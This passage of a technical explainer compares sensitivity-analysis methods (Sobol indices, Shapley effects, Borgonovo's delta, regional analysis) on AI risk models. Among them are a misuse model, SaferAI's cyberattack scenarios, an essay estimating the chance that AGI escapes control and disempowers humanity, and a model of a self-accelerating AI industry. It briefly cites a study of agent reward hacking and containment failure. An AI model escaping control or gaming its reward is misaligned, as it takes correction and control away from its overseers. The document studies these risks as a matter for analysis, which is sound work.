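The standardised rank regression coefficient of input *j* is *b*ⱼ times the standard deviation of that input's ranks, divided by the standard deviation of the output's ranks. Without ties, the two standard deviations are equal, so the coefficient is *b*ⱼ, the change in the output's predicted rank when the input moves up one rank and the other inputs' ranks stay fixed.

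In the eight-run example, the coefficients are 0.82 for *x*₁ and 0.43 for *x*₂, so they separate the two inputs much more clearly than the PRCCs of 0.97 and 0.90.

When the inputs are independent, the squared coefficients add up to the share of variance in the output's ranks that the regression explains. For the misuse model they are 61%, 26%, 6% and 1%, the same as the squared rank correlations. The two measures differ when inputs are correlated. With a correlation of 0.7 between log *N* and log *u*, the rank correlation for uplift more than doubles to 0.56, but its regression coefficient only falls from 0.25 to 0.24 and still describes the effect of changing uplift alone. The squared coefficients can no longer be read as shares of variance, though, because they add up to 80% while the regression explains 95%.

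Rank regression needs about as many runs as the PRCC and also assumes that the output moves in one direction with each input. Iooss (2011), in *Revue sur l'analyse de sensibilité globale de modèles numériques*, gives an example where that assumption fails. A model calculates the annual cost of a dike from five uncertain inputs, including the river's flow and the dike's height. A higher dike prevents floods but costs more to build. In a rank regression on 100 runs, the squared coefficient for height was only 0.06, yet height accounted for roughly 20% of the variance when Iooss included its non-monotonic effects and interactions. The regression explained 73% of the variance in the ranks, a sign that it had missed something.

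### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the output's variance without assuming that any effect is monotonic. The first-order index of an input is

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

Suppose the analyst fixes *X*ᵢ at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for every value of *X*ᵢ. The numerator is the variance of those averages. It is the part of the output variance that *X*ᵢ causes on its own, and also the average amount by which learning *X*ᵢ would reduce that variance.

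The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all inputs except *X*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

The total index of *X*ᵢ is the share of the output variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except *X*ᵢ. If it is zero, *X*ᵢ can be fixed at any value in its range without affecting the output, but a first-order index of zero isn't enough to justify fixing it.

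In the threshold example, capability is the only input, so its first-order and total indices are both 100%, while its PRCC is −0.17. In the sine problem, *x*₂ has a first-order index of 44% even though its rank correlation is zero. *x*₃ changes the spread of the output but not its average, so it has a first-order index of zero and a total index of 24%.

Analysts usually estimate the indices from two independent samples of *N* runs, *A* and *B*. For each input *j*, they copy *A* and replace column *j* with the one from *B*. Each row of the copy differs from the same row of *A* only in input *j*, so half the average squared difference between their outputs, divided by Var(*Y*), estimates the total index. Each row of the copy shares only input *j* with the same row of *B*, so the covariance between their outputs, divided by Var(*Y*), estimates the first-order index.

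With *k* inputs, this takes *N*(*k* + 2) runs. Iooss writes that estimating a single index to 10% precision often takes about 10,000 runs per input. For the dike, he used 700,000 runs and repeated the calculation 100 times to get confidence intervals.

A risk model that multiplies a few numbers can run that many times in seconds. For a slow model, the analyst can fit an emulator, a fast approximation trained on a limited number of runs, and calculate the indices from that. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, an emulator trained on 1,000 runs of a ten-input model of metal strength matched a direct calculation with two million runs, while the direct method was unreliable with only 1,000. The analyst can also estimate first-order indices from existing PRCC runs by cutting an input's range into slices and comparing the variance of the average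 output across slices with the total variance of the output.

### The misuse model on the raw harm scale

The variance shares calculated earlier for the misuse model (64%, 28%, 7% and 1%) are Sobol indices of *log* deaths. The results for deaths themselves are very different. Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola (2012), in *Moment Independent Importance Measures*, derive an exact formula for a product of independent lognormal inputs:

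*S*ᵢ = (e^*v*ᵢ − 1) / (e^*V* − 1)

Here *v*ᵢ is the variance of the input's natural logarithm and *V* is the sum of these variances, 6.94. For *h*, *v* is 4.41, so the index is (82.2 − 1)/(1,029 − 1), or 7.9%. The total index is

*T*ᵢ = 1 − (e^(*V* − *v*ᵢ) − 1) / (e^*V* − 1)

| Input | Share of variance in log deaths | First-order index, deaths | Total index, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 64% | 7.9% | 99% |
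| *N* | 28% | 0.6% | 86% |
| *u* | 7% | 0.06% | 39% |
| *s* | 1% | 0.01% | 7.5% |

The first-order indices add up to less than 9%, so over 90% of the variance comes from interactions. With the safeguards and uplift at their medians, raising the number of attempts (*N*) from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.09 expected deaths a year if each success kills one person (*h* = 1), but 90 if each success kills 1,000. The effect of *N* therefore depends almost entirely on *h*. Their interaction accounts for 48% of the variance, and learning both would remove 57%, compared with the 8.5% that their first-order indices add up to.

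The interactions vanish on a log scale. Multiplying attempts by ten adds 1 to log₁₀ deaths whatever the value of *h*, so each input's first-order and total indices are equal. The choice between log deaths and deaths depends on whether the analyst wants to know the order of magnitude or cares about the number of people killed. But an analyst who saw only the first-order indices for deaths might fix uplift at its median because it explains only 0.06% of the variance on its own, even though its total index is 39%.

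Simulation would be a poor way to obtain these figures. The distribution of deaths has such a long tail that estimating even its variance to within 10% would take around 100 trillion runs. Without an exact formula, the analyst would have to analyze the logarithm of deaths, limit the tail and explain why, or choose a measure that doesn't rely on variance.

### Shapley effects for dependent inputs

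When inputs are correlated, Sobol indices also stop measuring the percentage of variance that each input explains. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that the variance no longer divides up in a unique way. In the misuse model with correlated *N* and *u*, the first-order index of uplift for log deaths is 34%, but its total index, which should include the first-order effect, is 3%.

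Shapley effects come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Suppose the analyst learns the inputs one at a time in some order and credits each with the variance it newly explains. An input's Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders:

*Sh*ᵢ = Σ [|*A*|! (*k* − |*A*| − 1)! / *k*!] × [*c*(*A* with *i*) − *c*(*A*)]

The sum covers every set *A* of inputs that excludes *i*, |*A*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *c*(*A*) is the share of variance explained by knowing all of *A*.

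For log deaths, only the order in which the analyst learns *N* and *u* matters. If *N* comes first, it explains 43% and *u* then adds 3%. If *u* comes first, it explains 34% and *N* then adds 12%. Averaging the two orders gives 28% for *N* and 18% for *u*. The effects for *h* and *s* are 53% and 1%, and the four add up to 100%.

According to *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022), the main advantages of Shapley effects are that they are never negative and always add up to one, even with dependent inputs. They are also useful when independent inputs interact, because they split each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For deaths in the original misuse model, the Shapley effects are 47% for *h*, 37% for *N*, 14% for *u* and 2% for *s*. These are easier to read than two columns of Sobol indices that add up to 9% and 231%.

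However, an input can have a positive Shapley effect even if the model doesn't use it. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives the example of a model whose output is *X*₁, with a second, unused input that has a correlation of *ρ* with *X*₁. The second input's Shapley effect is *ρ*²/2, or about 25% of the output variance when the correlation is 0.7. This is useful for an analyst deciding what to measure, since the second input carries information about *X*₁, but it would mislead a developer looking for something to change, since changing the second input alone would not affect the output.

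The analyst needs the joint distribution of the inputs, including their correlations, and many model runs. Ten inputs have about 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually samples only some of them. Iooss and Prieur needed 730,000 runs for the sine problem, which has only three inputs. An emulator trained on 200 runs gave satisfactory results, but accuracy fell quickly when it was trained on 100 or 50.

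### Borgonovo's delta

Variance is a questionable summary of uncertainty when the output has a long tail. In the misuse model, the standard deviation of annual deaths is about 325. If the analyst learned that each success would kill 5,000 people, the standard deviation would rise to 600, even though only three of the four unknowns would remain. Borgonovo and colleagues criticise variance-based measures partly because new information can increase variance.

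The delta index, which Borgonovo proposed in 2007, uses the whole distribution of the output instead:

*δ*ᵢ = ½ E[∫ |*f*(*y*) − *f*(*y* | *X*ᵢ)| d*y*]

Here *f*(*y*) is the output's probability density and *f*(*y* | *X*ᵢ) is its density once *X*ᵢ is known. The integral is the area between the two curves, and half of it is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one curve into the other. The expectation averages that amount over the possible values of *X*ᵢ. Delta is zero only if the output is independent of the input, and it equals 1 when computed for all the inputs together.

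Delta requires neither monotonic effects nor independent inputs. It is also the same for deaths and log deaths, because taking logs rescales the axis without moving probability between outcomes. For a product of five identically distributed lognormal inputs, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate a first-order Sobol index of 0.012 and a delta of 0.160 for each input. Applying their formulas to the misuse model gives deltas of 0.38 for *h*, 0.20 for *N*, 0.09 for *u* and 0.03 for *s*. Learning *h*, the deaths per success, would move 38% of the probability on average.

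The ranking here matches the PRCC ranking, but a different measure can change the order. In the metal strength model, the input that ranked third by Sobol indices ranked second by delta.

A direct calculation of delta takes about *kN*² runs, or four million for four inputs and 1,000 draws. Castaings, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling Strategies in Density-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, reduce this to (*r* + 1)*N* by rearranging the columns of one sample *r* times, so the number of runs no longer depends on the number of inputs. They found that one version of this design gave, in small samples, falsely high values for the least influential inputs. Delta cannot be negative, so noise does not average out to zero for an irrelevant input. A dummy input, as used with the PRCC, shows how large this error is.

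Like the PRCC, delta would not change if the deaths in the worst 1% of runs were ten times higher.

### Regional sensitivity analysis

A developer may care mainly about whether the harm passes some limit. In regional sensitivity analysis, the analyst splits the runs into those above and below a threshold and compares each input's distribution in the two groups, as Hoare and colleagues did for epidemics of more than 100 infections. A common measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

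*D*ᵢ = max over *x* of |*F*(*x* | harm above threshold) − *F*(*x* | harm below threshold)|

*F*(*x*) is the share of runs in a group where the input is at most *x*. The distance is 0 if the groups have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. For a threshold of 100 deaths a year in the misuse model, a very large sample gives these results:

| Input | Median in all runs | Median in runs above 100 deaths | Distance *D* |
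|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 32 | 2,200 | 0.80 |
| *N* | 100 | 660 | 0.54 |
| *u* | 0.0032 | 0.0051 | 0.27 |
| *s* | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.11 |

The medians show, as no single coefficient could, that the estimated chance of a severe year depends mostly on the tail beyond the expert's 90% range, because deaths per success exceed 1,000 in about 70% of the runs above the threshold.

The method does not assume monotonic effects, and the analyst can apply it to existing runs if enough of them exceed the threshold. Only about 14 of 1,000 runs do, so a distance must reach roughly 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level. Those 14 runs are enough to detect *h* and *N* but not the other two. Detecting *s* would take about 11,000 runs in total.

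Regional analysis compares one input at a time, so it can miss inputs that are dangerous only in combination. *Sensitivity analysis based on regional splits and regression trees (SARS-RT)* looks for such combinations with regression trees, which split the runs repeatedly on different inputs. A tree might show, for example, that nearly all the severe runs have both many attempts and high deaths per success. The analyst can also record each run as 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, then calculate Sobol indices for that result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does this for a model of AI progress. For correlated inputs, Il Idrissi and colleagues have adapted Shapley effects to the same kind of question.

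### A procedure for evaluators

In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods on three environmental models and found generally similar rankings. They considered the choice of input ranges particularly critical for every method. In the workflow they describe, the analyst often has to return to an earlier step. The version below adapts that workflow to a deployment risk estimate.

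1. **State the decision.** The output should be the quantity on which the decision depends. For a decision about whether to deploy, this might be expected deaths or the chance of more than 100. For a choice between two safety filters, it is the difference in harm between them. Anything that the developer chooses, such as the release condition, should be fixed within each analysis.

2. **Run the model and plot the results.** The analyst plots the output against each input and looks for impossible values. When Newman and colleagues' crop model produced plants with unrealistically large leaf areas, they went back and narrowed the ranges responsible. In a misuse model, a success probability above 1 would be a similar sign. A death toll that is merely shocking is not a reason to narrow a range.

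3. **Test monotonicity and dependence.** The share of rank variance explained and the medians within slices will reveal most reversals. For dependence, the analyst lists the pairs of inputs that have a common cause, starting with those that have the widest ranges, and either adds the cause to the model or tries several correlations.

4. **Use the PRCC as a first screen.** The analyst adds runs until the order settles and compares the coefficients with those of several dummy inputs. A low coefficient justifies dropping an input only if step 3 found no reversal and no strong correlation involving it.

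5. **Confirm the ranking with a second measure.** The choice depends on what the earlier steps found. Sobol indices suit reversals and interactions, and Shapley effects suit correlated inputs. Delta is better for outputs that span many orders of magnitude, and regional analysis for a decision that depends on a threshold. If the analyst can put numbers on the benefits of each option, the expected value of partial perfect information is more useful than any of these. Two measures that agree may still both be wrong, because they use the same ranges and the same equation.

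6. **Repeat the analysis with different ranges and a different model structure.** Newman and colleagues describe a proposal to draw the ranges themselves at random and repeat the ranking for each draw. The structure needs separate treatment. For example, the misuse model gives every attempt one chance to get past the safeguards. If misusers tried ten times and each try had an independent chance *s*, the probability of getting through would be 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰. The median number of deaths would rise from 0.3 a year to nearly 3, while the inputs would stay in the same order. Stable rankings are therefore no evidence that the estimate itself is stable.

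7. **Publish the ranges and code with the ranking.** Readers need each input's distribution and where it came from, the assumed correlations, the equation, the number of runs and the values of both measures. Tadepalli publishes replication code for every figure and table. With that, a critic who thinks a range is too narrow can widen it and see whether the top-ranked input changes.

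## What have sensitivity analyses of AI risk models found?

Searches of preprints and the web in early December 2026 found no AI risk model whose inputs had been ranked by partial rank correlation. Recent uses of the method are mostly in disease models, such as the avian influenza study by Fatoyinbo and colleagues. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) also applies it to a model of how witnesses respond to an emergency, with a separate analysis for each number of witnesses because the number of equations changes with it. The searches may have missed an AI example, most likely among the epidemic-style models of AI agents that appeared in 2026.

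The gap is not very surprising, because most AI risk models multiply a handful of numbers. The analyst already knows whether each input raises or lowers the result, and can use measures that need far more runs. Analysts have applied such measures to a few models, but the outputs they studied are as different as annual losses from cyberattacks and the chance that AI research starts to accelerate itself.

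### Nine cyberattack scenarios

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* comes closest to a deployment estimate. It reports two sensitivity results for its nine scenarios, both covering the same four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success.

The first result uses Borgonovo's delta, which measures how far learning one factor's value would shift the distribution of total risk. SaferAI calculated it at three levels of AI capability: no AI, the AI of late 2025, and an AI model that can solve every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total risk. SaferAI took this to mean that all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

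Inputs can contribute unequally even when no single input explains the spread. In the misuse model with four inputs, for example, delta is 0.38 for deaths per success but only 0.03 for the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. SaferAI's ranges for ransomware attacks on smaller companies also suggest unequal contributions. If the four factors were independent and roughly lognormal, the probability of success would account for about 45% of the variance in log losses, the number of groups for 30%, the attacks per group for 15% and the damage for 10%. The corresponding deltas would run from about 0.3 down to 0.1.

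SaferAI's sampling may also make the deltas look more alike than they would if the factors were independent. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so knowing the number of attackers helps predict the other three factors.

For its second result, SaferAI used the Shapley rule to divide the change in risk when attackers start using AI among the factors. It applied the rule to a difference between two averages instead of to variance. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI worked with logarithms, so each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its mean with AI to its mean without.

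In an invented example, AI doubles the mean number of attackers but slightly lowers the mean damage:

| Factor | Mean with AI ÷ mean without | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 2 | 0.69 | 43% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.25 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Probability of success | 1.6 | 0.47 | 29% |
| Damage per success | 0.8 | −0.22 | −14% |

Risk rises by a factor of 3.2. SaferAI scales the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%, which makes scenarios easier to compare but hides the size of the change in risk. Ratios of 1.07, 1.02, 1.05 and 0.98 would produce almost the same shares, but risk would rise by only 12%. The method also multiplies the factors' separate means, and that product differs from the mean risk when the factors are correlated.

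SaferAI found no consistent main driver. A factor that mattered greatly in one scenario could be insignificant in another, or reduce the risk. The steps within an attack varied in the same way. Gaining initial access was among the most important steps in many scenarios with the AI of late 2025, but its contribution was negative in others.

The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would make police detection more likely, and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. But in the one scenario that human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Correcting an estimate that was 70% too low would more than triple it, which could easily change which factor contributes most. The pattern may therefore reflect the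 simulated experts' caution about quantities.

The delta and Shapley results measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Suppose nobody knows whether a successful attack does $1 million or $40 million in damage, but AI does not affect the amount. Damage would have a large delta and a Shapley share of zero. If instead AI raised the number of attackers from exactly 10 to exactly 20, that number would have a large Shapley share and a delta of zero. Delta helps someone decide what to measure more precisely, while the Shapley attribution helps a defender understand what AI changes about attacks.

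### "Dissolving" AI risk

An earlier analysis, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, is a 2022 essay that a health economist entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. It estimates the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), once invented, escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. The essay breaks this outcome into six steps, adapted from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, and the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

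The economist surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The last column of the table applies SaferAI's logarithmic method to the gap between those 14 and the whole group.

| Step | Average, all | Average, experts | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | −5% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% | 8% |
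| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 23% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 2% |
| This grows until AGI permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% | 62% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 10% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** | |

The fifth step, whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI, is the largest contributor to the gap, but more than a third of the gap comes from elsewhere. The essay instead attributes almost all of the gap to that step.

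The economist then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, which the essay presents as its best estimate of the risk.

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. When the six answers are drawn independently, the ordinary mean of their product equals the product of their means, so the ordinary mean of the simulations must still be 18.7%, apart from sampling error and small adjustments to the data. The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* results, is lower than the ordinary mean unless all the results are equal.

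Suppose there are two equally likely cases, one with a 20% risk of catastrophe and the other with a 0.2% risk. In 1,000 repetitions, we would expect about 101 catastrophes, or 10.1%, which is the ordinary mean of the two risks. Their geometric mean is 2%. The geometric mean is also inconsistent, because applying it to the chances of survival, 80% and 99.8%, gives 89.4%, which implies a risk of 10.6%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds removes the inconsistency but still gives a risk of only about 2.2%.

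The geometric mean is also unusually sensitive to answers near zero. If one of the 42 respondents changed one answer from 1% to 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall by about a tenth, while the product of the averages would barely change. Because the economist had changed answers of exactly 0% to 1%, a respondent who wrote 0.01% had more influence on the result than one who wrote 0%.

The essay's other main claim, that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, depends on mixing different people's answers, though not on the geometric mean. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect containment to fail, and sampling each answer independently removes that correlation. The essay acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

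An extreme case with two respondents shows the effect. One answers 90% for all six steps and the other answers 30%.

| Method | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Share of results below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw each step independently | 4.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Keep each person's answers together | 26.6% | 2.0% | 50% |

Keeping the answers together raises the expected risk nearly sixfold but does not change the geometric mean, so an analyst who relied on the geometric mean would not notice that the independence assumption mattered. In the real survey, respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%. That is somewhat higher than 18.7%, as we would expect if the answers were positively correlated, although people may simply estimate the six steps and the whole inconsistently.

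To find the most informative steps, the economist compared the answers in simulations with a risk below 3% with those in simulations above 35%. This is a form of regional sensitivity analysis that leaves out the middle of the distribution. The two groups differed most on whether anyone would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task and whether AGI would grow powerful enough to disempower humanity. The essay's summary instead names the difficulty of alignment as the best early indicator, which does not match the analysis. The economist also compared the groups visually, without calculating a distance or other statistic for each step, and warns in the essay that such graphs are easy to misread.

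The first of those two steps also needs care because the essay counts only catastrophes from AGI that is out of control. A simulation can therefore have a low risk because someone would probably order AGI to cause a catastrophe, even though, as the essay notes, AI would still kill most people. A developer who read the ranking without checking how the output is defined could draw exactly the wrong conclusion.

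In 2023, another group built an interactive version of Carlsmith's six steps in Analytica, a visual modelling program. It includes estimates from experts who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. Their median risk estimate was 9.15%, but they disagreed widely. The model fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each step and multiplies independent draws from these distributions. In one example, half of the resulting risks were below 1% and a tenth were above 15%.

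The Analytica model also lets users increase the disagreement while keeping the median answer to each step fixed. Doing this from Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% lowers the median risk to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean. The direction of the effect depends on how the analyst words the steps. If the model instead listed things that must all go right to *avoid* a catastrophe, more disagreement would raise the median risk. The 2022 essay therefore seems reassuring partly because it describes catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that needs every step to happen.

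### A self-accelerating AI industry

Tadepalli's October 2026 analysis has the clearest leading input. The analysis concerns a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI research fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, even if computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

In this model, an explosion requires two ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = *g*ᵥ / *g*ᴿ

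capability returns = *k* × *s* × *g*ₕ / ((1 − *σ*) × *g*ᴿ)

The first compares how fast AI becomes cheaper to run on a given task (*g*ᵥ) with how fast the research workforce grows (*g*ᴿ). If efficiency doesn't keep up, each improvement takes more research than it enables. The second tests whether AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough to keep the remaining human work from becoming a bottleneck. It uses the growth in the length of task that AI can complete (*g*ₕ), the share of that growth due to software (*s*), the distribution of task lengths (*k*) and how easily one research task can substitute for another (*σ*).

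Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently 200,000 times, recorded whether an explosion occurred, and calculated first-order Sobol indices for that yes-or-no result. Growth rates in the table are logarithmic, so 0.92 means multiplying by about 2.5 each year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, *g*ᵥ | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Research workforce growth, *g*ᴿ | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
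| Distribution of task lengths, *k* | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, *σ* | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software share, *s* | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Growth in task length, *g*ₕ | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli says that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input distributions are meant to span the published evidence, which is too noisy to support a precise figure. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

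The indices add up to only 61%, so interactions account for the rest of the variance. Learning the five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove 24% of the variance. Because the inputs are independent, the remaining 76% is the total index for efficiency growth, which consists of 45% from its own effect and 31% from interactions. The interactions arise because an explosion requires both ratios to exceed 1. If efficiency grows too slowly, the capability inputs make no difference.

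Growth in task length has a near-zero index because its range is narrow and capability returns already exceed 1 in 85% of the draws, so learning its exact value would rarely change the result. This doesn't mean that capability is irrelevant, since a wider range or a lower baseline could move growth in task length up the ranking.

Efficiency growth ranks first partly because its range is wide. Tadepalli combined four published estimates of efficiency returns (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09), giving half the weight to the first. The resulting distribution makes a value as low as 0.09 practically impossible, even though one source reported it. Sampling from the four estimates separately, with the same weights and each source's own uncertainty, would include that low value. Efficiency returns would then exceed 1 in about 57% of draws, close to the published 56%. Including the low estimate would also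 widen the spread in efficiency growth, so its first place does not seem to depend on how the estimates were combined.

The PRCC would suit this model well if the analyst ranked the lower of the two ratios instead of the yes-or-no result, which would produce too many ties. The lower ratio always falls as workforce growth rises and never falls as any other input rises, so the PRCC would have the right signs. However, the equations already give those signs, and the PRCC would not show that 31% of the variance comes from interactions with efficiency.

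In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) simulated an AI agent incident using assumed inputs and found that agent capability had the strongest simple correlation with an incident.

### Can any of the rankings be reused?

The three main analyses differ in almost everything that determines a ranking.

| Analysis | Output | Source of the ranges | Main result |
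|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Annual losses from nine types of attack | Mostly simulated experts | No dominant factor |
| *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* | Probability that AGI escapes control and causes catastrophe | Survey of 42 people | Two steps best separate low-risk from high-risk results |
| Tadepalli | Whether AI progress keeps accelerating | Published growth estimates, with chosen weights | Efficiency growth leads |

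The models differ in their inputs and definitions, so the findings that efficiency leads, that containment leads and that no factor leads are not directly comparable. SaferAI's model does not include efficiency growth as an input, and Tadepalli's does not include the number of criminal groups. "Capability" means the hardest benchmark task an AI model can solve in SaferAI's scenarios, but the share of research tasks that AI can do at all in Tadepalli's model.

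None of the three describes the release of a particular AI model. The 2022 survey asked about AGI in general, and its respondents could not have known what safeguards or test results a developer would have in 2026. Tadepalli's inputs describe industry-wide trends, which a single release would barely change. Measuring such a trend, like the growth of competitors' workforces, could not reduce a developer's uncertainty about the harm from its next AI model.

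SaferAI's scenarios are more relevant because they estimate harm from misuse and take benchmark results as inputs. But they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, so the ranking leaves out the developer's safeguards. Adding them could change the order. Suppose the share of attacks that get past the safeguards could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, with equal probability for each doubling. In the same rough calculation as before for the ransomware scenario, the safeguards would account for about 41% of the variance in log losses. The probability of success would account for about 27%, down from 45%, and the number of groups for about 18%, down from 30%.

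The ranges are easier to reuse than the rankings. A developer assessing the same kind of ransomware attack could start from SaferAI's estimates of the number of groups and the cost of recovery, replace the capability estimates with its own test results, and add a range for its safeguards. It would then have to calculate a new ranking. It would also need to check the ranges it reused, especially those that came only from simulated experts, because SaferAI's analysts describe their results as illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.
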